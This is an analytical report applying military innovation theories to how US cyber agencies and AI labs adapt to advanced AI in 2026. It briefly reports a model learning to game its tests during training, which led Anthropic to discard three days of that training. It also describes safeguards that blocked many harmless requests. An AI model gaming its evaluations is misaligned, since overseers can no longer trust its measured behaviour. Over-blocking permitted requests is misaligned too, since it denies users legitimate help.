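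Ukrainian units first used commercial drones in 2022 to offset Russia's greater numbers. Small units and volunteer networks tested tactics, saw the results almost at once, and attracted money if they succeeded. A unit led by Robert Brovdi became the model for others. In February 2024 the government created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch. Zhuiko describes senior leaders as combining these methods rather than inventing them.

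He concludes that Rosen's model is incomplete rather than wrong, because it describes militaries that learned at an industrial pace. His figure of two years counts from 2022. Counting from 2014, when the conflict began, gives ten years, which is still much faster than carrier aviation.

Ukraine's experience also supports Rosen's argument about careers. In 2025 the government put Brovdi, a businessman before the invasion, in command of the whole drone branch. War allowed a practitioner to reach the top in about three years because his results were visible and his country needed them. Rosen found something similar in the American submarine force of the Second World War, which changed its tactics largely by replacing cautious captains with younger ones. However, the Navy was much slower to understand how sinking merchant ships was affecting Japan's economy.

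Cyber defense falls between peace and war. Defenders face attackers every day, as Ukrainian drone crews do, but an agency that suffers a breach will almost certainly still exist next year. It has regular chances to learn, but not the fear that made Ukraine act on what it learned.

### Cyber Command's AI programme

Cyber Command is the closest match to the armed forces that Rosen and Grissom studied. Its AI programme began with outside pressure, when Congress required a five-year AI plan in the defence law for fiscal year 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The command set up an AI task force in 2024, inside the unit that defends the country against foreign hackers. In November 2025, Brigadier General Reid Novotny became its first chief AI officer. These steps all came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview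 in April 2026, so the command had already recognised at least part of the problem.

Novotny came from the Air Force and the Maryland Air National Guard. CDO Magazine lists posts in intelligence, cyber policy and Cyber Command's planning staff, as well as a master's degree in computer security. He therefore had more standing inside the command than an outside expert would have. Graham (2026), in *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command*, credits him with pushing the command to embrace AI. This makes him more like Moffett than Mitchell.

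In April, Novotny told Axios (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*) that he was building systems that would let operators switch between models, including Chinese ones. The command was testing different levels of human oversight, but he ruled out fully autonomous tools. He was also running pilots of commercial AI using the command's first dedicated AI budget.

The command's request for that budget rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for 2027, which is still only about 3% of the nearly $4 billion it controls. It expects to request $124 million in 2028, then $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. The planned fall could mean that the early money pays for development and later costs will move to ordinary budgets, or that AI is still a project with an end date. Rosen's theory puts less weight on the total, since he found innovation no harder in lean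 years than in rich ones.

Cyber Command's plans for the money are mostly about speed. They include faster analysis of intelligence and malware, faster attack planning, and access to language models on classified networks. By Rosen's definition, these changes are reforms unless they alter what the command does or which of its people matter most.

A new theory of victory for Cyber Command would have to start from its existing one, persistent engagement, which means constantly confronting adversaries outside American networks. Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the Marine Corps' cyber command, told a conference in April that AI would strain this approach because the military built it around a few sophisticated opponents. The approach becomes harder to sustain if AI enables many unskilled groups to attack. AISI's cyber ranges could help officers explore alternatives, much as war games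 helped the interwar Navy. But the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), by the officer who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, mainly describes AI as adding speed and scale to the command's existing missions.

The Army has gone further in redesigning daily tasks. Its Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made of AI agents in roles such as network analyst, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The team is still only a design, but Rosen's definition may apply if the Army fields such teams and gives human analysts different work. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* calls the service's adoption of AI "a methodical march."

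In September 2026 Ronzelle Green, a rear admiral in the Coast Guard Reserve and former head of research at an intelligence agency, replaced Novotny as Cyber Command's AI chief. Novotny had served about ten months, compared with Moffett's twelve years. Clare warns that leaders who move on before a project is complete get neither credit for its success nor blame for its failure, and ten months is too short for a leader to earn either.

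### Who reaches senior rank

Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, testified that the Pentagon had recognised for several years that its approach to building cyber talent was not keeping pace (Sutton, 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). In the autumn of 2025 the defense secretary approved CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to change how the military recruits, trains and keeps cyber specialists. By Sutton's account, that decision came years after the department recognised the problem.

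The plan creates an organisation to manage talent, an advanced training centre and an innovation centre, all of which Rudd described in his statement as still under construction. He said the command wanted to develop cyber officers at every level, including those who would one day succeed him, though he made his own career mainly in Army special operations. His aim is close to Rosen's promotion pathway, but he has much less power to create one than Moffett had.

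Moffett ran a bureau inside the service that promoted his aviators, whereas Rudd commands people on loan from the armed services, which promote them by their own standards. Sutton's office oversees cyber personnel matters, but the armed forces still control those not specific to cyber operations. Supporters of a separate Cyber Force see this as a reason to create one. Without it, a board of infantry officers or ship captains can decide whether to promote an excellent specialist trained by Cyber Command.

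Some officers with cyber experience do reach high rank. The Record's *Cyber National Mission Force to get new commander amid broader leadership turnover* reported that Lorna Mahlock, a Marine general who had led that force since 2024, would receive a third star and take the second most senior post at U.S. Cyber Command. Her replacement, Matthew Lennox, came from Army Cyber Command. But Mahlock's career was broad. According to U.S. Cyber Command, she deployed to the Middle East, worked in the Marine Corps' legislative affairs office, and served as the Corps' chief information officer before taking a senior job at the NSA. Her rise shows that cyber work is compatible with promotion, but not that specialising in it leads to promotion.

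It may be too early to test Rosen's argument fully on cyber and AI officers. The Army created its cyber branch in 2014, so on Rosen's 24-year timetable, lieutenants who started their careers there that year would become generals in the late 2030s. The Army announced a career field for AI and machine-learning officers in December 2025, and on the same timetable the first lieutenants to start there would become generals in about 2049. Transfers in mid-career could shorten both periods, as they did for King and Halsey.

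The best evidence for testing Rosen's theory would be a count of how many cyber or AI specialists the services promote to each rank compared with other officers, but no such count is public. Two chief AI officers are too few to show a pattern, and both came partly through reserve careers rather than the usual active-duty route. There is even less evidence on civilian staff at the NSA and CISA. Both agencies can hire senior people from outside instead of waiting a generation for specialists to rise, although CISA has had trouble hiring at all.

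### Whether tools spread upward

Cyber Command has plenty of experiments, but there is much less evidence that the useful ones spread. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reported that current and former officials could not say where the command's AI work was centred. One command official said everyone was doing "their own 'home brew' thing". Several sources wanted Green to bring the projects together.

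Grissom would see promise in this, because units that build their own tools are taking the first step he describes. The later steps are not publicly visible. Rudd said that many pilots were already affecting operations, but not which ones operators had started or how many other units had adopted them. The command does plan to copy its 2024 task force across the organisation, which would spread a method from one unit to many. However, pressure from Congress helped create that task force.

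If Green closes the home-made projects to create a single programme, he could end the experiments before anyone knows which ones work, but leaving them alone may mean that each unit solves the same problem separately. Ukraine let units compete on results and then put the successful methods into a formal structure.

There is hardly any public evidence on whether staff tools spread upward at the NSA or CISA. The NSA's secrecy hides any such cases, and CISA's public advisories describe attacks and defences rather than how its staff work. Axios reported that in April 2026 the NSA had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, so CISA's staff could not experiment with it.

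More people may soon be able to build such tools. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported the Pentagon's training plan in November. But training alone does not create a promotion pathway, and a newly trained analyst who builds something useful still needs a superior who can adopt it.

### Building careers for AI specialists

Rosen's theory implies that the services should start with the posts that lead to the highest ranks. They could reserve command of some cyber units for officers who have qualified in AI, and offer a short course so that colonels and Navy captains can qualify too. Congress did something close to this for aircraft carriers in 1926. If the services refuse, Congress could impose a similar requirement, and Cyber Command would have qualified commanders within a few years rather than in the 2040s.

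Cyber Command would also need to keep its chief AI officer for about five years, as long as Clare's innovators took, and judge that officer by how many units change their methods. To support change from below, each service could set up a small office that tests operators' home-made tools within weeks and pays for the best. Operators should be able to follow their tools to the next unit and receive credit for them at promotion time. Otherwise the service would rely on people like Davis's advocates, who did not care what happened to their careers.

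This remedy is harder to design for AI than it was for carrier aviation. A pilot's skill in 1925 was still useful in 1935, whereas much of what an officer learns about one generation of models may be out of date within a year. Promotion boards would therefore do better to reward officers for reorganising a unit around automation than for expertise in a particular tool. The services would also have to protect the junior jobs in which future commanders learn. If AI agents take over the analyst roles that Task Force Lexington has mapped out, the Army could gain a faster defence but lose the entry-level jobs in the career path it has just created.

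## The capacity to adopt: staff, money and organisational age

An agency may be unable to adopt a useful tool built by one of its analysts, even when the analyst's superiors want to. Everyone who could test the tool may be busy responding to intrusions, or it may not work with an old database. Posen, Sapolsky and Rosen try to explain what makes an organisation willing to change, while the adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, concerns whether it is able to.

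CISA is a natural test of how staffing affects adaptation, because it lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, shortly before the AI advances of 2026. No presidential order or rival agency could have replaced those people quickly.

### What an innovation demands

Horowitz's theory begins with a country first showing what an innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other countries can then try to adopt it, look for a way to counter it, ally themselves with a country that has it, or stay neutral. He argues that their choice and its success depend largely on whether they can afford the innovation and make the organisational changes it requires.

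Financial intensity is the amount of money needed to adopt an innovation. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and it is lower when civilians use the same technology. Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he gives the railway as an example of civilian use. Nineteenth-century companies built dense rail networks to move goods, and armies could then use them to move soldiers. Stealth technology has no civilian market and is expensive and complex, so few countries can copy it.

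Organisational capital is the ability to change doctrine, training and ways of working. *Book Review*, a critique of Horowitz's book in a student journal, explains how he estimated it for armed forces. He used internal documents to judge how narrowly a force defined its critical task, and budgets to judge how much it experimented. He measured organisational age as the number of years since the country's last change of regime or major defeat. Older organisations have more settled routines, more people who can block a decision, and more members whose standing depends on existing methods.

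An organisation can change methods more easily if it defines its critical task by the result it wants, but some confuse their purpose with their usual method of achieving it. Horowitz's example is the US Army in Vietnam, which relied so heavily on overwhelming firepower that it struggled to take up counterinsurgency.

Horowitz uses these variables to predict which countries gain from an innovation. Expensive innovations tend to strengthen countries that are already powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. When an innovation demands a lot of organisational change, the first country to adopt it keeps its lead for longer.

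### A cheap innovation that older groups rejected

Horowitz's four main cases are aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battleships and suicide bombing. Adopting suicide bombing is the closest of the four to adopting AI, because it is cheap but requires a group to change how it works. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) compares terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, including those that never used the tactic.

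Money can't explain why most groups did not use suicide bombing, since a widely cited estimate put the cost of one bomb at $150. The organisational demands were a much greater obstacle. A group had to recruit and train people differently, persuade them to die, and accept the loss of members who might have valuable skills. Hezbollah was new and had no established way of operating when it began the first sustained campaign, in Lebanon in 1982. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long experience of other methods, never adopted the tactic. The Palestine Liberation Organization adopted it only during the uprising that began in 2000.

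Horowitz found that very young religiously motivated groups were likely to adopt suicide bombing and that the probability fell sharply as groups aged. Contact with an experienced group also helped groups adopt it. Al Qaeda had money and committed members in the 1990s, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite their theological differences.

For an innovation of this kind, the theory predicts that young organisations with broadly defined aims will adopt first, followed by those that can learn from them, and that old, successful organisations will adopt last. The order may reverse for an innovation that only improves existing methods, because experience and established skills help. A forecast about AI therefore depends on whether defenders can use it within their present routines or have to replace those routines.

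### Measuring capacity before the result is known

The theory may be circular, because it explains nothing if the only evidence that an organisation had the capacity to adopt is that it adopted. The reviewer in *Book Review* complains that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital. The reviewer also doubts that age reduces it, since an old organisation may have survived because it was good at adapting.

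Horowitz anticipated the problem and replied that researchers should measure capacity just before the innovation appears. That answers the logical objection, but capacity is still hard to measure. Terrorist groups publish no research budgets, so he relied mainly on their age.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged that measure in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), pointing out that he calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their youth may simply reflect when the tactic was popular. Gilli and Gilli thought size would be a better sign of rigidity than age.

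Gilli and Gilli also accused Horowitz of treating every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as a group that could not. When they added a measure of how much each group stood to gain, the theory's main variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Their measure, a count of the enemy's armoured vehicles, was crude, and Horowitz objected that bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations. But the distinction between being unable and being unwilling to adopt is important for any agency. Gilli and Gilli did not reject the wider idea that organisational capacity affects adoption, and found in separate work that organisational problems limit the spread of drone warfare.

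One way to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of will is to look at what an organisation tried and failed to get. An agency that asks for specialists but can't hire them lacks capacity. If it has specialists but assigns them to its old methods, the obstacle is more likely a lack of will.

### Scoring CISA

The table applies Horowitz's variables to CISA, using judgements where the public evidence is thin.

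| Variable | What makes adoption easier | CISA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | A low price | Good: AI labs have already paid to develop the models |
| Civilian use | A large commercial market | Good: private security teams buy similar tools |
| Critical task | A purpose defined by results | Mixed: a broad mission, but one that relies heavily on advice |
| Experimentation | Spare money and staff | Probably poor: few spare staff, and no access to Claude Mythos Preview in April |
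| Organisational age | Few settled routines | Good on paper: Congress created the agency in 2018 |

The critical task is the hardest to score. Protecting infrastructure is a broad aim that allows almost any method, including automated defence. But if CISA's staff see issuing advice as their job, they may judge a year by the advisories they issued rather than the intrusions they prevented.

*CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, wants people who can "pivot from day to day". Such flexibility is an advantage in Horowitz's theory. However, Andersen wants generalists because resources are limited, and a generalist will know less about the equipment in any particular power station or waterworks.

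CISA was created in 2018, but its routines predate that because it inherited staff and duties from an older part of the Department of Homeland Security. Yet if the cuts of 2025 count as a shock comparable to a lost war, its organisational age is only about a year and it should be unusually adaptable. Gilli and Gilli's preferred measure also suggests greater adaptability, because a smaller agency should be more flexible. On that reading, both measures imply that losing a third of its staff made CISA better at adopting AI, which is hard to believe.

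This is probably because neither measure captures skill. *Book Review* criticises Horowitz for leaving out the education of the workforce. The omission may matter little for a large army that can train recruits in bulk, but it matters a great deal for a small agency that relies mainly on its specialists' knowledge.

### The cuts and the rehiring

Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, attributes the loss of about a third of CISA's staff to attrition and to cuts linked to DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that nearly 1,000 people quit or lost their jobs. Together, these figures imply that CISA's staff fell from roughly 3,000 to a little over 2,000.

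Andersen announced earlier in 2026 that he planned to hire 300 people. In late June Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, promised to refill about 600 posts, which would still leave CISA about 400 people short of its former size. Mullin also said the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". Taken literally, that would mean it needed more than 4,000 people, so either he was speaking loosely or he thought CISA was too small even before the cuts.

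On 9 September Andersen said that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, about two-fifths of Mullin's figure and a quarter of the loss. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that operational teams and regional staff had priority. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) describes the aim as rebuilding core teams. DiMolfetta reports that the rebuilding was still under way in late October.

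The clearance queue is an example of implementation lag. If a clearance takes six months and AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 while the recruit waits.

Some of the damage may also be permanent, because new recruits don't have the contacts and experience of the people they replace. Bhakta (2026), in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, reported in June that lawmakers and experts questioned whether CISA could recover.

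### How a cut reaches the work

The effect on advice is the easiest to see. Those who left included David Stern, whom Greig describes as the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Such a programme can continue after its organiser leaves, but companies may no longer know whom to call. The shift to generalists also weakens advice, because a water company that wants to know whether an AI agent can safely control its pumps needs an adviser who understands pumps.

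Fewer staff should also slow CISA's binding directives, because staff have to identify the dangerous flaw, find out which agencies run the affected software, set a deadline they can meet, and pursue those that miss it. But there is no public evidence that the cuts delayed any directive, and CISA issued its new rules on security updates in 2026, after most of the losses. Its overdue regulation on breach reports is also weak evidence that the cuts caused delays, because the law behind it dates from 2022. Geller reported in September that the agency was finalising the regulation while it rebuilt.

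Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), reports that a May 2025 memorandum cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Two former heads of testing warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". CISA could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it has no one free to test an AI product, it must either trust the seller or wait. Outsiders may then mistake the delay for reluctance.

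Democratic members of Congress wrote in August that little was known about how the cuts had affected CISA. They asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate.

### What hinders defenders who want to use AI

In November, GAO published a broader assessment of AI in cyber defence, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), based on a review of research and agency documents, interviews with specialists, and a meeting of experts over several days. GAO judged that the government was still moving too slowly to match the threat, although it did not measure the delay.

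The experts named cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of integrating new tools as organisational obstacles. They also pointed to poor data, outdated governance frameworks, fragmented regulation and too little information sharing. No widely accepted criteria exist for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence.

Of these obstacles, only cost clearly falls under Horowitz's financial intensity. Skills, integration and outdated frameworks are close to his idea of organisational capital. But no single agency, however flexible, can create common test criteria or make the whole industry share data. Horowitz treats capacity as something each organisation has, so his theory leaves out obstacles that organisations can remove only together.

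GAO listed 16 policy options without choosing among them. Two would strengthen the workforce by building AI expertise and maintaining skills in current methods. Others would require a person to authorise consequential actions by AI, or restrict autonomous systems in important functions until someone certifies them. Those measures could prevent serious mistakes, but they would keep some of the approvals that Lohn blames for slow defence.

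*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a mid-2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the best results so far came from pilots and controlled settings, and noted that almost all the relevant technical experts work in the private sector. A pilot can succeed because a few enthusiasts supervise it closely, but a permanent service needs enough trained people to run it every night.

Private organisations have gone further, and the most advanced are not the youngest. Nott (2025), in *Organizational Adaptation to Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, reviewed 25 studies and found the greatest readiness in organisations with mature security systems, dedicated AI teams and established governance, with central banks and financial institutions in the lead. This seems to contradict Horowitz's prediction about age, unless these institutions were mainly using AI to improve work they already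 did. Nott also relied on published documents, which he accepts may present an idealised picture.

### The barriers inside the US military

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study of how the US military adopts AI. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, industry, universities and Ukraine's armed forces. He identified eight barriers to adoption: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight.

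Steckler's examples show that money is often available when change fails. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. It treated the drones as accessories for pilots, and the Shadow's slow take-off and sensitivity to weather made it hard to use alongside the Apaches. Some units deployed without their drones, yet the Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the programme and kept it until 2025. Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods, then keeps the one it chooses for too long. A cyber agency could repeat the mistake by buying a poor AI tool and defending the purchase for years.

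A smaller example, closer to cyber defence, comes from the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen in 2024. An AI-based software update was ready for a US warship, but nobody had prepared the crew to trust it, and the captain postponed it because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

Steckler argues that a total war with an equal opponent would reduce most, but not all, of these barriers. Ukraine's experience supports this. During the war, it cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, but other delays remained. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send Ukraine F-16 fighters, the first arrived in August 2024, and they took several more months to have much effect.

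He wants the military to recruit more technical talent, put some of those people in fighting units, and reward candour about failure without waiting for a war, which might leave too little time to change. But he thinks the barriers will be hard to remove quickly without a threat to the country's survival. He bases this judgement on interviews and cases, and did not test it against peacetime successes such as carrier aviation.

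Some of the eight barriers don't apply to cyber agencies, which don't need factories, batteries or launch equipment. Steckler accepts that software is simpler to build and scale than drones. The remaining barriers are mostly organisational, and agencies cannot count on a war to remove them.

### Does cheap AI solve the problem?

AI tools are cheap compared with most military equipment. Creating a leading model takes a lot of computing power, but running one takes far less, and commercial customers share the cost of development. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network at a median cost of $168. At that price, an organisation could attack its own network once a week for less than $9,000 a year. Testing a real network would probably cost more, but it would still cost far less than one specialist's salary.

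Dealing with the results is harder. Each weekly test could produce a list of weaknesses, and staff have to decide which are real, find the owner of each machine, and install fixes without stopping the organisation's work. Cheaper testing could even make a small team slower, because the list would grow faster than the team could clear it.

Cheap AI therefore lowers the financial barrier but does little about the organisational one. GAO's experts still named cost as a barrier, which can include integration and training as well as the software. Access can also be a problem when an AI lab gives a new model only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

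The organisational barrier matters more for some uses of AI than for others. In the 2018 article, Horowitz wrote that Project Maven, a Pentagon system that used AI to analyse drone footage, was fairly easy to adopt because it did not threaten any high-status job. The military had more trouble with the X-47B, a drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and never funded its production. An AI assistant that summarises alerts for CISA's analysts resembles Maven, while a system that isolates infected machines without asking the analysts is closer to the X-47B.

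Attackers may find the second kind of change easier. A new criminal group has no analysts to retrain or approvals to abolish. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to exploit stolen and weak passwords on a large scale. This case fits Horowitz's prediction that newcomers adopt early, but doesn't prove it, because experienced state hackers are better at hiding their use of AI.

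Horowitz argues in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that most early leads in AI will be hard to keep because the technology has so many civilian uses, though its military use could require a great deal of organisational change. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, who can buy much of the technology that attackers use, but they will benefit only as fast as they can reorganise around it.

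### Building capacity before demanding change

If the theory is right, the president and Congress should treat CISA's staffing as part of its response to AI. The agency needs enough people to keep up its current defences while others learn new methods. The quickest gain may come from giving recruits unclassified work while they wait for clearance, such as helping local utilities install updates.

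CISA could also create a small new unit with a task defined by results, such as cutting the time a group of hospitals takes to fix dangerous flaws. The unit would need its own budget for experiments and permission to abandon tools that fail. Because it would have no old routines to protect, it could try automated methods sooner than the rest of the agency. It could gain practical knowledge by exchanging staff with banks and security companies that already use AI in their defences.

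Many hospitals and small utilities will never have the capacity to run such tools themselves. In Horowitz's theory, a country that can't adopt an innovation can rely on an ally that has. CISA could similarly provide AI-enabled defence as a shared service, as the president's June order partly envisaged. CSIS proposes that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches and then pass the routine data collection to a research centre, which would free some CISA staff to work on the shared service.

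CISA should keep its testing and its manual skills as it automates, because an unchecked tool could fail in every hospital at once. It should also record its capacity now, before the results are known. It could use its year-long review to publish how many specialist posts are vacant, how much staff time goes to experiments, and how many approvals a new tool needs. If those figures improved over the year but its methods stayed the same, a shortage of capacity would no longer be a good explanation for its slow adaptation.

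## AI labs as organisations that must adapt

Unlike CISA, Anthropic had people to spare for learning new methods in 2026. From early April the company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to join the effort, and product teams stopped developing most new features. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

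Military innovation theory tries to explain why large security organisations seldom adapt quickly. The theory seems to apply to companies too, and AI labs seem to lack the features that slow armies down. But the labs have other reasons for delay that no army shares.

### Translating the theory

Most elements of the theory have an equivalent at a lab, and every equivalent fails somewhere.

| In the theory | Closest equivalent at a lab | Where the match fails |
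|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Government, board or investors | They want different things, and none has full authority |
| Rival services | Competing labs | No common superior divides missions or money between them |
| Mavericks | Safety and security staff | They can leave and found a rival |
| Promotion pathway | Internal rank and hiring | A lab can hire a senior specialist from outside |
| Doctrine | Published safety framework | The lab can rewrite it at any time |

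Posen's politicians feared an enemy and had authority over the military, but at an AI lab the fear and the authority belong to different people. A board can dismiss the chief executive and investors can withhold money, but neither is responsible for the country's defence. The president is, but the president's legal power over a company's products is uncertain.

Military innovation theory leaves out customers, yet they can make a lab change faster than anyone else can. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its safeguards passed risky requests to an older model. Users normally saw a notice when this happened, but not when the safeguards flagged possible distillation, the practice of training a small model on a larger one's answers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how this angered AI researchers. Anthropic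 apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

Rivalry between labs also differs from rivalry between military services. The US Navy built Polaris to win a mission that the government could award. Labs compete for customers, most of whom are buying help with their work rather than protection from hackers, so a lab can win without improving security.

Insiders at AI labs can move to a rival or start one, whereas Posen's officer had only one possible employer. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Being able to leave makes dissent less risky for the insider, but the organisation that most needs a reformer may lose one. Labs also do not have to wait twenty years for their specialists to reach senior rank, so Rosen's main reason for slow change hardly applies.

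### What slows a company down

Posen argues that armies stagnate because each has a monopoly and rarely meets an enemy, whereas AI labs have competitors and often face adversaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to misuse Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, questions whether armies will gain as much from AI as companies have, because commercial AI benefits from plentiful data, frequent practice and the rule of law, while war is rare, confusing and lawless. Those commercial conditions should also help a company learn quickly from its mistakes.

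But while an army with a bad doctrine loses battles, a lab that releases a dangerous model mostly endangers other people's networks. A lab that is too cautious, on the other hand, loses sales at once.

Anthropic's own documents show the pressure. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that deliberately blocked many harmless requests, and the company admitted that users found them too broad. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which it said had real downsides with customers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that it came with lower costs for some users, adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for businesses. These changes don't prove that Anthropic weakened its safeguards to please customers, since better safeguards can also be less intrusive, but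 they suggest that the company had to satisfy its customers.

Competition has also affected the labs' safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to new risks in September 2025, but described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the strictest of the three, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise not to train a more dangerous model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

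Each of these positions is reasonable for a company on its own, because a lab that stops while others continue gives up its influence without making anyone much safer. But together they make each lab's caution depend partly on the caution of the others. Interservice theory predicts that rivals will push one another to change. Rivalry among AI labs pushes them to build stronger models, but it also gives each an excuse to hold back on safety.

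### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already rewritten its policy when it announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first companies to receive the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before anyone else had a comparable model.

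The trigger is hard to date. Before the announcement, Anthropic had spent a few weeks using the model to find flaws, and many partners had been using it for several weeks. Training was under way by February, when Anthropic discarded three days of it because the model was learning to game its tests. Anthropic therefore probably took some weeks to recognise the problem and decide what to do. The White House issued an order 56 days after the announcement, though it had to consult far more people.

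The release was an adaptation by Rosen's definition, because Anthropic took on a new task, preparing defenders before a launch, without giving up any of its old ones. It said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone. In the month before Fable 5 came out, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the less restricted Mythos 5, so the general public got a guarded version of this class of model 63 days after the April announcement. On 6 October the company opened three levels of access to security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work.

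The Stimson Center thought that temporarily restricting access may have been right for the first model of its kind but would be a bad habit. Restriction leaves a few companies to decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. It also does nothing about slow patching, and the Center noted that the administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The criticism is fair, although it applies more to the government than to Anthropic, which has no power to make other companies install updates. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to the work.

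### Competence and control

A government that relies on a company for a security technology has a problem that Posen's ministers never had with the Royal Air Force. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that the state wants both competence and control from private experts but cannot maximise both. The experts' competence is greatest when they are free to work as they like. But the state also wants enough control to stop them from neglecting its needs, or from developing or selling what it fears. Strict rules and oversight increase control but make the experts less useful.

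They argue that how a government handles the trade-off depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intensely the government is competing with other powers.

| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Expected form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Joint work with companies |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation: voluntary codes, little enforcement |
| Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own capacity |
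| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation: binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

They tested this on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. The US government worked jointly with companies in the 1990s and regulated softly from the 2000s to the mid-2010s. It then tried to build up its own expertise, for example by founding the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and turned to hard regulation in the early 2020s. Each arrangement disappointed officials, which led them to try the next. Changes of party in the White House matched these shifts much less well. For instance, the soft regulation under George W. Bush continued under Barack Obama.

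The third phase is the weak point in the theory's account. Johansen and Kruck treat technological change as moderate in the mid-to-late 2010s, partly because the number of AI patents stopped rising for a time. But in *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. If change was already strong, the theory should have predicted hard regulation several years earlier than it came. The four phases also come from one country and one kind of weapon. Johansen and Kruck recommend cyber technology as a next case, and one arose in the summer of 2026.

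### Nineteen days in June

By the theory's measures, both pressures were strong in 2026, so it predicts hard regulation. The president instead chose soft regulation in the order of 2 June, with a voluntary framework for early access to models, but that choice lasted ten days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of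 this kind.

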